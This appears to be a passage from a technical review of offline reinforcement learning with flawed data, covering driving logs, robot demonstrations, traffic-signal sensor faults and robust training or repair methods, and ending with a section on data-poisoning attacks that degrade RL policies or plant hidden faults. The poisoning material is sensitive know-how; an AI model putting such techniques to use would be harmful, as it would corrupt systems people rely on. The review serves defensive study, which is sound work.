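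Logging the applied thrust describes the physics correctly, but the policy must still issue commands. If the thruster remains weak, the policy must command 0.8 to get a thrust of 0.4. A good log therefore contains both the commanded and the applied thrust, as in *OOD-RL-Bench*'s simulation of stuck actuators.

### Driving logs

The states in a driving log come from perception software, which finds vehicles in camera images and laser scans and estimates their positions. Small errors in these positions matter when researchers use them to calculate speeds and actions. If a track has ten positions per second and one is wrong by 5 centimetres, the accelerations calculated around it are wrong by 5, −10 and 5 metres per second squared, and the middle error alone is large enough to look like emergency braking.

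Smoothing removes such false jumps, but it can also remove real ones. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) explain that Waymo's software estimates each position from past and future frames. They argue that this suppresses abrupt braking, stop-and-go movement and delays in starting at green lights in the data. The recorded states also contain information from future frames that a car on the road would not have, which is similar to the look-ahead leakage in binned hospital data.

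Researchers checked the Waymo dataset against their own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix, filmed in January 2023. The dataset contained too few short gaps between vehicles and sharp decelerations. A policy trained on such data could learn to follow too closely, because the vehicle ahead rarely brakes hard in the data.

The comparison used 38 car-following episodes from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo. On average, the Phoenix episodes differed more from the Waymo episodes than the Waymo episodes did from one another. A comparison of 13 Phoenix lane changes with 200 from Waymo gave a similar result. Smoothing may explain only part of this difference, since the Waymo recordings come from several cities and predate 2021, and the researchers acknowledge that driving software has since changed. The reported significance for car-following (p < 0.0001) is also too strong, because the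 test treats 29,450 pairwise comparisons as independent evidence although they all involve the same 38 Phoenix episodes.

Traffic light data are a weaker part of the Waymo dataset. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 360,000 scenes with traffic lights and found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. The car's cameras record the lights that apply to its own approach, so most other approaches have no data. Some recorded states are also wrong, and in the original data 15.7% of vehicles appear to run red lights. A policy trained on these data could learn that driving through a red light is normal.

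Yan and colleagues inferred traffic-signal states from vehicle movements and from standard rules about which lights can be green together. Their method filled every gap and reduced the estimated rate of red-light running to 2.9%. This figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method selects signal states that agree with the vehicles' movements and the red-light-running rate measures that same agreement. If a driver ran a red light, the method might change the recorded light to green.

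Dangerous events are nearly absent from large driving datasets, according to *RCG* (2025), which generates crash scenarios for training. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez tested whether training could make better use of the few that exist. All the policies were trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on more than 100,000 Waymo scenes, but they differed in how the training data was sampled. The table gives collision rates in 1,000 unseen simulated scenes for the policies trained by sampling individual moments.

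| Moments sampled more often | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None (uniform sampling) | 16.0% |
| Those that hand-written rules rate as dangerous or complex | 8.0% |
| Those with rare expert actions | 6.5% |
| Those where five simple imitation models disagree about the action | 5.5% |

The gains are large, but these sampling methods could also amplify sensor errors by sampling bad records more often. A false acceleration of −10 would count as a rare action, and a wrongly recorded traffic light can make the imitation models disagree. The comparison does not separate difficult moments from badly recorded ones.

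### Robot demonstrations of uneven quality

People who demonstrate tasks to a robot differ in skill and style. If half of them guide the arm to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, a policy that learns the average action will steer straight into it. If an operator pauses to think, the policy may also learn to stop at that point. With remote control, the operator reacts to slightly delayed video, so if the log matches each action with the robot's state at the same instant, that state is one the operator had not yet seen.

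The opposite problem occurs when the recordings have no delay but the robot in use does. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, trained policies for simulated robots on delay-free data and then ran them with observations 4, 8 or 16 steps old. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ordinary CQL and implicit Q-learning scored below 10 on every dataset when the delay was fixed, on the usual scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

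The researchers' own method predicts the current state from the last observation and the actions taken since, and trains the policy on these predictions. It scored between 72 and 113 on the robot Hopper, but below 10 on another robot, HalfCheetah, with a fixed delay of 16 steps. It also requires a known limit on the delay.

Better demonstrations did not always help. With a fixed delay of 8 steps, the HalfCheetah policy scored 27.8 when trained on data from a moderately good controller, but only 5.1 on expert data. This may be because delays push the robot into awkward positions that an expert rarely enters, so expert data contain few examples of recovering from them. On Hopper, expert data worked better (113.1 against 85.0).

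### Logs from cautious controllers

Factories, power plants and communication networks usually run controllers that keep conditions within a narrow range. A cooling system may record a million temperatures between 18 and 22 degrees and none at 30. The log then contains no information about how to recover from 30 degrees, however long it is.

A good controller can also hide the effect of its own actions. Suppose it increases the cooling just enough to cancel any extra heat, so the temperature stays at 20 degrees. If the log omits the heat load, it shows only that the temperature is the same under strong and weak cooling, and a policy may learn that cooling has no effect. This resembles confounding by severity in hospital data, with heat load in place of illness severity.

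Equipment and controllers may also change during data collection. Suppose opening a valve by 10% used to cool a machine by 1 degree, but cools it by 3 degrees after engineers install a stronger pump. If 80% of the records come from before the change, a model that doesn't account for it learns an average effect of 1.4 degrees. To cool the machine by 3 degrees, a controller using this model would open the valve by about 21%, which would now cool the machine by 6.4 degrees.

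The effect of a new controller is harder to judge if other conditions change at the same time. For example, if engineers install a new controller in November, its lower energy use may be due to the weather. Recording the date of each change and the controller version behind each action helps researchers separate the data from before and after the change, but they still lack data on both controllers in the same weather.

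The Smith predictor, which dates from 1957, is an established industrial remedy for known delays. It uses a delay-free model of a plant to estimate the plant's present output. Zhan and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit. Both approaches depend on an accurate model, so an unrecorded pump replacement could make their predictions wrong.

### Traffic signals with missing and noisy data

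Traffic signals are useful for studying sensor faults because researchers can corrupt the detectors at a simulated intersection and measure the resulting queues. Real detectors fail often. *Sim2Signal* (Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which 25% reported no data and the others were missing an average of 29% of their measurements. *HALight* (2026) adds that cities may have too few detectors to cover every lane.

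Research on traffic signals controlled by reinforcement learning does not always account for imperfect data and sensor failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports delays 11% to 31% shorter than with an optimised conventional system at one intersection, but leaves both problems to future work. A 2019 study by Rodrigues and Azevedo, described in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), had already simulated sensor failures and used random dropout in training to make a signal more resilient.

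Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, trained traffic-signal policies directly on faulty data from a simulated intersection with four approaches of three lanes each. The state had 965 numbers, nearly all showing whether a small section of road was occupied. Every six seconds, a deep Q-network chose which traffic movement would get a green light, and shorter queues earned higher rewards. Training lasted 50 simulated hours. The researchers compared the results with a well-tuned signal on a fixed timetable.

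| Corruption | When performance dropped |
|---|---|
| Each vehicle goes undetected with probability p | The policy beat the fixed timetable while p was below 80% |
| Each road section gets a random "occupied" or "empty" value with probability p, and rewards also become noisy | The policy fell below the fixed timetable once p passed 10% |
| The farthest part of each 400-metre lane is invisible | Performance fell sharply only when more than 70% of the lane was invisible |

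Missing vehicles may do less harm than random noise because random losses roughly preserve which queues are longer. If half the vehicles disappear, queues of 20 and 10 look like queues of about 10 and 5, and the policy can still choose the longer one. But 10% random noise adds nearly 50 nonexistent vehicles across about 960 mostly empty road sections, which can easily hide the difference between two real queues. The noise also affected the rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong sensor readings.

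Liu and Ma fitted a curve to the results for missing vehicles:

S = a(1 − e^(−λ(1 − p)))

S is the policy's score, p is the share of vehicles missing, a is about 396 and λ is about 7.5. According to this curve, the policy loses about 2% of its score when half the vehicles are missing, 22% at 80% and 47% at 90%. The same formula fitted a set of language tasks with λ = 3.5, which means they lose about 15% when half the data is missing. The formula therefore implies that reinforcement learning is less sensitive to missing data than the language tasks are, although Liu and Ma conclude from its higher λ that it is more sensitive to corruption. The evidence for greater sensitivity comes from the results for noise.

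The researchers also tested imputation, or filling in the missing data. The signal policy had no information about which vehicles were missing, so any empty section of road might have been a gap in the data. To vary the accuracy of the filled-in values, the researchers started with correct values and replaced some with random ones. Imputation helped only when many vehicles were missing and the filled-in values were accurate. When nearly all the filled-in values were random, imputation did the most harm with about 60% of vehicles missing.

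A practical imputation method, which marked an empty section as occupied if enough vehicles were around it, showed no clear benefit. With 60% of vehicles missing, its score differed from the score without imputation by 22 points, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.14). More training also did not recover all the performance lost to corruption.

Real detector faults are less evenly spread than in this experiment. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varied the share of lanes with faulty detectors and the share of vehicles those detectors missed. The share of vehicles missed had a much larger effect. A controller that also used data from connected vehicles lost less performance than one that used only detected queues.

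### What simulated sensors leave out

A basic simulator gives a policy the exact position of every vehicle at the right time. Real detectors have limited range and fail for hours, and a storm can disable several at once. Adding random noise to a simulator may not reproduce these patterns.

Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions during training so that the policy learns to cope with many of them. Rafi and colleagues tested this approach and 17 others on ten road networks modelled on real places. They trained policies in one traffic simulator and ran them in another that stood in for the real world. They then added one type of difference at a time, including four kinds of sensor problem:

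- random noise in the vehicle counts
- detectors stuck at zero for a whole simulated hour
- detection zones of only 10 to 100 metres
- combinations of all three

Among the individual sensor problems, short detection zones caused the largest typical loss and failed detectors the smallest. This fits Liu and Ma's finding that policies did well until they received data on less than about 120 metres of each lane.

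No method improved performance reliably across the sensor problems. A network that reconstructed the true readings had the best typical result. For detector failures, even the best method in each test often did worse than making no adjustment. One likely reason is that a reading of zero can mean either an empty lane or a broken detector, so a policy trained to distrust zeros may perform worse when most detectors work. The randomised training also used failure rates of 10% to 30%, while the tests ranged from 5% to 70%.

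Delayed actions caused the largest losses in the benchmark. Policies made a decision every 10 seconds, but the traffic signal changed 20 to 60 seconds after each decision, so two to six requests were waiting at any time. Training under a delay helped little on its own. Methods that predicted what traffic would be like when the signal changed removed most of the loss, even though they always assumed a 20-second delay.

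Randomisation worked better when the signal equipment blocked some of the policy's actions. Real traffic signals enforce minimum green times and fixed sequences, and in three of the five tests these rules blocked about 43% of possible changes. The lights then stayed the same, so the action carried out differed from the one the policy had chosen. Performance recovered most when training with random rules was combined with a filter that replaced each forbidden action with the best permitted one.

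These results come from transfer between two simulators, with one random seed per run, so small differences between methods mean little. The large effect of delay is more convincing because it appeared with two different base controllers.

Random faults may also miss the most harmful cases. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) first trained connected vehicles to merge onto a highway despite random sensor faults. A second program then learned to choose the most disruptive faults, such as making another vehicle appear farther forward and faster than it was. The vehicles' rewards fell steadily as this program improved. This was a worst-case test, so training with random faults may still prepare vehicles for ordinary ones.

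An alternative is to repair the readings before they reach the policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed missing traffic data with a generative model trained on several cities, in *MDRC*. In simulations of seven road networks, this reduced average travel time by 12.75% when sensors had failed. They also tested the reconstruction on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels switched off. The method relies on another system to flag unreliable readings, and the experiments did not measure how often a real fault detector would get this wrong.

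## Can training tolerate or repair corrupted data?

Researchers can either change the learning algorithm so that corrupted records do less damage or correct the records before training. Both approaches have raised scores considerably in simulations with random, artificial noise, but many clinical and sensor errors are systematic.

### Noise added to three simulated robots

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested offline methods on recordings of three simulated robots learning to run, walk or hop. The recordings came from another program's training, so they mix clumsy and competent movement. In each test, the researchers added noise to one of the four elements in a random 30% of the transitions, on a scale of one standard deviation. They then ran the trained policies in an undisturbed simulator and scored them on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

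The table averages their scores over the three robots. EDAC trains a group of Q-functions and lowers the value of unfamiliar actions on which they disagree. RIQL is the researchers' own, more robust version of implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Method | Noisy states | Noisy actions | Noisy rewards | Noisy next states | Average loss against clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% |
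| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 17.0% |

Cloning's score barely fell, partly because cloning never uses rewards or next states, so two of the four kinds of noise cannot affect it. Its average score was also only 23.7, which left little room for a drop, while IQL still reached 43.6 on corrupted data.

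EDAC did best with noisy actions but failed almost completely with noisy states or next states. In a further test on the walking robot, corrupting just 10% of the transitions caused a large drop in performance. With adversarial noise, chosen to do as much harm as possible, IQL's average performance loss rose to 46.0% and RIQL's to 22.0%.

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience to its weighted imitation of the recorded actions. Each action gets a weight of exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the value of the action, V is the value of the state and β is a setting. A wrong Q-value changes how strongly the policy imitates an action, but the policy still learns only from actions in the data. The researchers prove that corruption adds at most this much to IQL's loss of performance:

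(2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(Mζ/N)

Here R is the largest possible reward, M measures coverage, ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of transitions. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 20,000 times R, so the bound gives little information about the actual size of the loss. It does show how the loss depends on the amount of data. If a constant share of the records is bad, ζ grows as fast as N and the bound does not shrink as data is added, which agrees with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues. The proof also assumes that the state values are correct, although corrupted data can distort them.

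### Why wrong next states hurt IQL most

IQL trains each Q-value towards the target r + γV(s′). Noise in the reward r shifts this target directly. Noise in the next state s′ can do more damage, because changing every joint angle and speed independently may produce a posture that the robot could never take. The value function was not trained on such states and may return an extreme number.

Yang and colleagues found that when next states were noisy, the training targets had a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning a small share of them lay very far from the rest. Noisy rewards barely changed the distribution.

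Standard training minimises the squared error, which gives extreme targets a strong influence. Suppose 99 records of an action have a target of 50 and one has a target of 5,000. The best fit under squared error is their mean, 99.5, so one bad record almost doubles the estimate.

IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, which usually reduces overestimation but makes this problem worse. With heavy-tailed targets, IQL keeps selecting estimates that are far too low and using them to compute new targets, so the values fall further with each round. A version with only one Q-function did better than standard IQL when next states were noisy, but worse in most other tests.

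### Three changes to IQL

RIQL first normalises the observations. For each measurement, it subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, both calculated over all states and next states:

normalised value = (s − μ) / σ

Normalisation keeps measurements with large values, such as a platelet count of 200, from dominating those with small values, such as a lactate level of 2. Earlier studies had found that it had little benefit on clean data, but it improved the results of implicit Q-learning (IQL) on corrupted data.

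The second change replaces the squared error with the Huber loss. If x is the difference between the target and the current Q-value, the loss is

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With the Huber loss, an error's influence on the fit grows with its size up to a threshold δ and stays constant beyond it. In the example with one target of 5,000, the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives an estimate of 50.01 instead of 99.5. Yang and colleagues prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the correct value even if the noise is heavy-tailed, as long as the noise averages zero.

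In medicine, however, a rare extreme value may represent a real death. Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and 5 of 100 patients die after one treatment but only 1 of 100 after another. Training with squared error estimates the treatments' values as 95 and 99. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 99.95 and 99.99, so the difference between the treatments almost disappears. A δ above 100 would give the correct values, but it would also let false values of that size influence the fit. The robot benchmark does not test this problem.

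The third change uses a low quantile of several Q-estimates instead of the lower of two. With five estimates, RIQL can use the second lowest, which is on average about 0.50 standard deviations below their mean, compared with about 1.18 for the lowest. The Q-functions disagree more about corrupted records, so using a low quantile reduces the values of those records more than those of clean ones. A lower value gives the recorded action less weight when the policy imitates the data.

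In a test with noise in all four elements, removing any one of the three changes lowered the score. The Huber loss mattered most.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

Ye and colleagues, whose theory gives less weight to records with few similar neighbours, also built a practical version called UWMSG. It trains ten Q-networks and measures how much they disagree about each recorded action. The weight of a record is

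1 / max(standard deviation of the ten estimates, 1)

If the standard deviation is 4, the record counts a quarter as much as usual. If it is 1 or less, the record keeps its full weight.

Ye and colleagues compared UWMSG with the same method without weights in 12 tests with corrupted rewards or next states. The weights raised the average total reward by 104%, from 1,084 to 2,213. But this is an average of raw rewards, which are much larger for the running robot, and two tests on that robot account for more than half the gain. On the hopping robot, the weights raised rewards by 15% to 36%.

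TRACER, an entropy-based method, also uses uncertainty to handle bad records. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) reports that TRACER achieved an average gain of 22.4% when random noise affected several elements at once, and outscored earlier methods in 7 of 12 tests with one noisy element. TRACER also did best in a simulated driving task.

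These methods assume that corrupted records make a model uncertain. Xu and Chen (2025) point out in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this may not always be true. A model can also be uncertain about a correct record because it describes a rare event. In hospital data, weights based on uncertainty could therefore reduce the influence of the few emergencies on record.

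### Models that learn from sequences

The Decision Transformer (DT) avoids Q-values altogether. It receives a sequence of recent states and actions, along with the total reward still to be achieved, and predicts the next action. It makes no Bellman updates, so a bad value cannot spread to earlier states through them. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) adds three safeguards to produce the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT):

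- Embedding dropout randomly blanks parts of the network's internal representation of its inputs, so that it does not depend on any single value.
- Gaussian weighted learning gives a record less influence if the network's prediction differs greatly from it.
- Iterative data correction replaces suspicious actions and rewards with the network's own predictions during training.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with methods that learn Q-values. Its test corrupts states more realistically than the 2023 benchmark, which corrupts states and next states separately. In the *ADG* test, a wrong state appears in both transitions that contain it, as a false glucose reading would in hospital data. If 30% of the states are wrong, 51% of the transitions contain at least one wrong state (1 − 0.7²).

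The table averages the scores with randomly corrupted states over the same three robots.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| RIQL | 22.7 |
| IQL | 28.1 |
| CQL | 37.1 |
| DT | 42.1 |
| RDT | 46.9 |

RIQL scored lower than ordinary IQL here. Xu and Chen also found almost no difference between the two under random noise in states, actions and rewards (34.0 for RIQL and 34.5 for IQL). In the original benchmark, RIQL had its largest advantage when next states had their own independent noise. That advantage doesn't seem to carry over to errors that affect two transitions in the same way.

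### Finding and repairing bad records

Liu and colleagues proposed repairing the dataset before training. Their method, also called ADG, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. To train such a model, researchers mix each sample x with random noise over a series of steps:

noisy sample at step k = √a × x + √(1 − a) × random noise

As k rises, a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the sample disappears into the noise. The model learns to predict the noise, which can then be subtracted. But if some of the original samples are corrupted, an ordinary diffusion model soon learns to reproduce the corruption as if it were real data.

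ADG avoids this in three stages:

1. It trains a detector only on the noisier steps, from 30 to 100. At these steps, the added noise largely hides the difference between clean and corrupted samples, so the model cannot easily learn the corruption.
2. It gives the detector the original samples without added noise and asks how much noise they contain. For clean samples the prediction should be close to zero. ADG scales the results from 0 to 1 and flags every sample above 0.20.
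3. It trains a second diffusion model on the samples that passed, then uses it to reconstruct the flagged ones.

The detector evaluates each sample within a window of 11 time steps. If a heart rate is 80 for five steps, 140 for one and 80 for the next five, the 140 stands out. Both detection and repair became much worse when the models could process only one step at a time.

The theory gives a measure of how clearly corrupted samples stand out:

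(size of the corruption)² × a / ((1 − a) × (prediction error)²)

Halving the size of an error makes it stand out only a quarter as much, so small errors are much harder to detect. A low detection threshold flags many clean samples and leaves little data for training the second model, while a high one lets corrupted samples through.

The next table gives average scores over 12 tasks, before and after repair. The tasks include the three robots with full and reduced datasets, a simulated robot in a kitchen and a simulated robot hand. The researchers chose the adversarial noise to lower the values predicted by an already trained Q-function.

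| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states only | 24.9 → 37.4 | 24.7 → 40.2 | 45.0 → 58.3 | 51.9 → 57.8 |
| Random, states, actions and rewards | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 51.8 → 55.7 |
| Adversarial, states only | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 57.6 |
| Adversarial, states, actions and rewards | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

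Every average rose, and in three of the four rows an ordinary DT trained on repaired data did better than RDT trained on unrepaired data. Repair took under an hour on one graphics processor, while training IQL took almost four hours.

Some results got worse after repair. With adversarial noise in the states, RDT's score on a hammering task fell from 116.6 to 93.4. Percentages can also make the gains look larger than they are. With random noise in states, actions and rewards, CQL's score improved by more than 1,000%, but only from 0.9 to 10.2.

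### Why deleting bad records is not enough

A simpler remedy is to delete the bad samples. Liu and colleagues had added the noise themselves, so they knew exactly which samples to remove, but deletion still did not fully restore performance, especially with small datasets. DT and RDT stopped working properly because deletion left gaps in their sequences. The paper presents these comparisons as charts without exact figures.

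Deleting corrupted data also removes correct values. When 30% of the states are wrong, discarding every transition that contains one removes about half the data. The loss is far greater for sequence models, because a 20-step sequence has only a 0.08% chance of containing no wrong state.

The researchers also trained IQL and RIQL on data without the samples ADG flagged. This did not consistently work better than training on the noisy data, and flagging more samples did not help. Even when they removed the remaining bad samples, policies trained on repaired data did better. A repaired state may be slightly wrong, but it keeps the connection between the steps before and after it.

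In another test, Liu and colleagues deleted 30% of the recorded actions by setting them to zero.

| Robot | Actions missing | After repair | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 3.8 | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Hopping robot (Hopper) | 14.0 | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 7.2 | 32.7 | 59.9 |

On average, repair recovered a little over half of the lost performance. The test resembles hospital data in which a missing infusion record looks like a dose of zero. But the missing actions were scattered at random, so the model could use recorded actions nearby, which would not exist if a hospital never transmitted pump data.

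### Training for flatter solutions

Xu and Chen changed only how training adjusts the network, leaving the data and the learning objective as they were. They suspected that corrupted data leads training to fragile solutions, where a small change in the network's weights causes a large increase in error. They therefore used sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for solutions where such changes increase error less.

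Each training step has two parts. The first moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest:

shift = ρ × gradient / length of the gradient

Here ρ sets the distance. The second part calculates a correction at this worse point and applies it to the original weights. Xu and Chen used this method only for the state-value network because that gave the best results in preliminary tests.

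| Corruption | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 → 44.4 | 34.0 → 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 → 36.0 | 38.2 → 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 tests, but RIQL got worse in 4 of its 12, although Xu and Chen describe the gains as consistent for both methods. Each result averages only three training runs. The best ρ varied from 0.1 to 1.0 with the robot, algorithm and type of noise, so users would need a way to choose it.

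### Fine-tuning with live data

Some robots can continue to learn after offline training. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of corrupted data in both stages. They corrupted 30% of the offline data and gave each trajectory collected later a 50% chance of corruption. The robot always received correct observations, and errors entered only when the program stored the data.

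Researchers found that corrupted data can give a policy a small probability of choosing each of many poor actions. This matters little if the policy always takes its most likely action. But during live learning it also tries less likely actions, so it wastes time on poor ones.

Their method, RPEX, keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second policy beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the program favours the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX adds a term based on

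(Q − V) / probability of the action

If an action is worse than average for the state, Q − V is negative. Dividing it by a small action probability makes the penalty larger, so RPEX strongly discourages actions that are both poor and unlikely. RPEX also limits the bonus for good actions to avoid overrating them.

The table averages the results over the three robots. Both versions started from the same RIQL policies.

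| Corrupted element | Before live learning | After live learning with RIQL | After live learning with RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

Live learning with RIQL lowered the average score from 58.4 to 54.9, while RPEX raised it to 75.2. Even RPEX did not improve on the offline policy when the states were corrupted. Running more training updates on each new piece of data helped only when the actions were corrupted. The method is also of little use where live trial and error is too dangerous, as with most drug treatments.

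### Poor actions that are recorded correctly

Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, tested a different kind of flawed data by replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. The simulator responded to these random actions, so the data were an uncorrupted record of poor behaviour. Such records can even be useful, because they show what happens when a controller acts differently.

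Houssaini and colleagues' method, DriftQL, generates several possible actions for each state. During training, it pulls them towards the recorded action but pushes them away from one another, so they do not all become the same. It also steers them towards actions with high Q-values. DriftQL did best at every noise level on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the lower noise levels, and DriftQL led only at 40% noise. They did not compare DriftQL with RIQL, RDT or ADG.

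### Which method leads under which corruption

The table lists the best average scores in the two offline benchmarks. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so only scores from the same benchmark are comparable.

| Corruption | Leading method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in actions | EDAC | 77.1 |
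| Random noise in rewards | RIQL | 70.5 |
| Random noise in next states | RIQL | 57.6 |
| Random noise in states | DT with ADG repair | 58.3 |
| Random noise in states, actions and rewards | RDT with ADG repair | 55.7 |
| Adversarial noise in states | DT with ADG repair | 60.4 |
| Adversarial noise in states, actions and rewards | DT with ADG repair | 54.1 |

EDAC is a risky choice despite its lead in the first row. Its score fell to 33.4 under adversarial noise in the actions, while RIQL scored 53.8. TRACER, which is newer than RIQL, may outperform it on some kinds of noise. The evidence favours sequence models, with repair where possible, for data in which the same wrong measurement affects several transitions.

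### Do the results carry over to real errors?

The benchmarks mostly scatter independent errors among correct records, whereas systematic errors alter many records in the same way. Suppose the blood pressure monitors in one ward read 10 mmHg too low for a year, and that ward supplies 30% of a dataset. A patient whose true pressure is 65 is then recorded at 55. Most such patients recover without a vasopressor, so a policy may learn to withhold the drug from patients whose pressure really is 55.

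None of the main defences would reliably detect this:

- The Huber loss limits the effect of extreme targets, but these patients' outcomes are ordinary.
- Uncertainty weights depend on disagreement between Q-functions. All the Q-functions learn from the same consistent records, so they may agree on the wrong value.
- ADG compares each reading with its neighbours, but all 11 readings in a window are too low by the same amount.

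If every monitor had the same constant offset, subtracting the mean during normalisation would remove it from the training data. But the policy would then make wrong decisions as soon as it received readings from an accurate monitor.

Real emergencies can also look like errors. A drop in blood pressure that lasts for one reading may come from a loose sensor or a real collapse. A repair model trained mostly on stable patients may smooth out the drop even when it is real, much as processing seems to have removed hard braking from the Waymo data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ADG relies on consistency over time and may have difficulty when conditions change abruptly.

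Choosing the settings is another obstacle, because δ, ρ, the ADG threshold and the number of Q-functions all affect the result. Robotics researchers can compare settings in an accurate simulator, but a hospital usually has only its flawed records. A setting that looks best on those records may be the one that most closely reproduces their errors.

Some of the simulations described earlier used more realistic errors, with less encouraging results. In the robot benchmark, IQL was the most resilient of the standard methods that use rewards, but in Frost and colleagues' insulin trial it did worse than the simulated clinician when trained on four-hour averages. In Rafi and colleagues' traffic tests, even the best remedy for failed detectors often did worse than making no adjustment. Neither study tested RIQL or ADG, which might have done better.

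A stronger test would use two versions of the same real records, one flawed and one accurate. For example, researchers could pair doses that nurses entered by hand with the infusion pump's log, or glucose monitor readings with blood samples taken at the same time. They could train one policy on the accurate version and others on the flawed version, with and without repair. Comparing the doses these policies recommend would show how much of the real error each method removes.

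## What can an attacker achieve by altering training data, and what can be guaranteed?

Most of the errors in the repair benchmarks were random, whereas an attacker chooses which records to alter. In recent experiments, altering 1% to 5% of the data was enough to severely degrade a policy's performance or to plant a hidden fault in a policy that otherwise worked normally. Certified defences offer mathematical guarantees against such attacks, but only up to a certain number of altered records.

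### Who could alter the data?

Many people handle a dataset before training. A contributor could upload false recordings to a public collection, a company that cleans or labels data could alter it, and a hospital employee could edit stored records. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard security procedures do not cover insiders, or outsiders who use false credentials or a trusted name to modify an existing dataset.

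*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tampering during data collection from tampering with stored records. If someone interferes with a car while it is recording, one false braking command changes the rest of the drive, so the paper counts altered trajectories. If someone edits the stored file, only the edited transitions change, so the paper counts altered transitions. Someone editing the file can also pick out the few transitions that matter most.

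Attackers also differ in what they know. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theory can inspect every record. Attackers in experiments usually know less about the training process, though some can train their own policy on the data to find its weak points.

Attackers' aims also vary. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), a study of classifiers, distinguishes attacks that lower overall accuracy from targeted attacks that cause failures only in chosen cases. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because average performance hardly changes. The paper adds that average success rates do not show how much harder some targets are to attack than others.

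### Lowering performance by removing rare behaviour

Offline learning already struggles with situations that are rare in the data, so an attacker can do a lot of damage by making them rarer. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated robots and in the driving simulator CARLA. They made small changes to 1% of the data so that rare sequences of states and actions resembled common ones. The table gives the average total reward for two of their four training methods.

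| Task | CQL, clean data | CQL, altered data | Cloning, clean data | Cloning, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 3,132 | 438 | 744 | 107 |
| Hopping robot | 3,158 | 380 | 3,450 | 384 |
| Running robot | 4,822 | 626 | 4,017 | 516 |
| Driving | 191 | 61 | 384 | 128 |

Across all four methods, rewards fell by 83% on average. They fell by 90% when the attacker first trained a policy on the data and used that policy to identify the rare sequences. An attacker with access to only 1% of the walking robot's data could lower the CQL policy's reward by 70%.

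Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by extending the coverage coefficient C from single state-action pairs to sequences. They calculate that the coefficient for a sequence of l steps can be as large as C to the power l. If C is 2, a five-step sequence could be up to 32 times as common under a good policy as in the data. The calculation assumes that, in each state, C also limits how many times more common an action can be under the policy than in the data. This is not always true, so the theory supports the idea that the coefficient can grow with sequence length better than it supports the exact rate.

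The experiments are stronger evidence. Altering rare sequences did more harm than altering random ones or those with high Q-values. It also did more harm than deleting the rare sequences, perhaps because the altered versions also distort the common behaviour.

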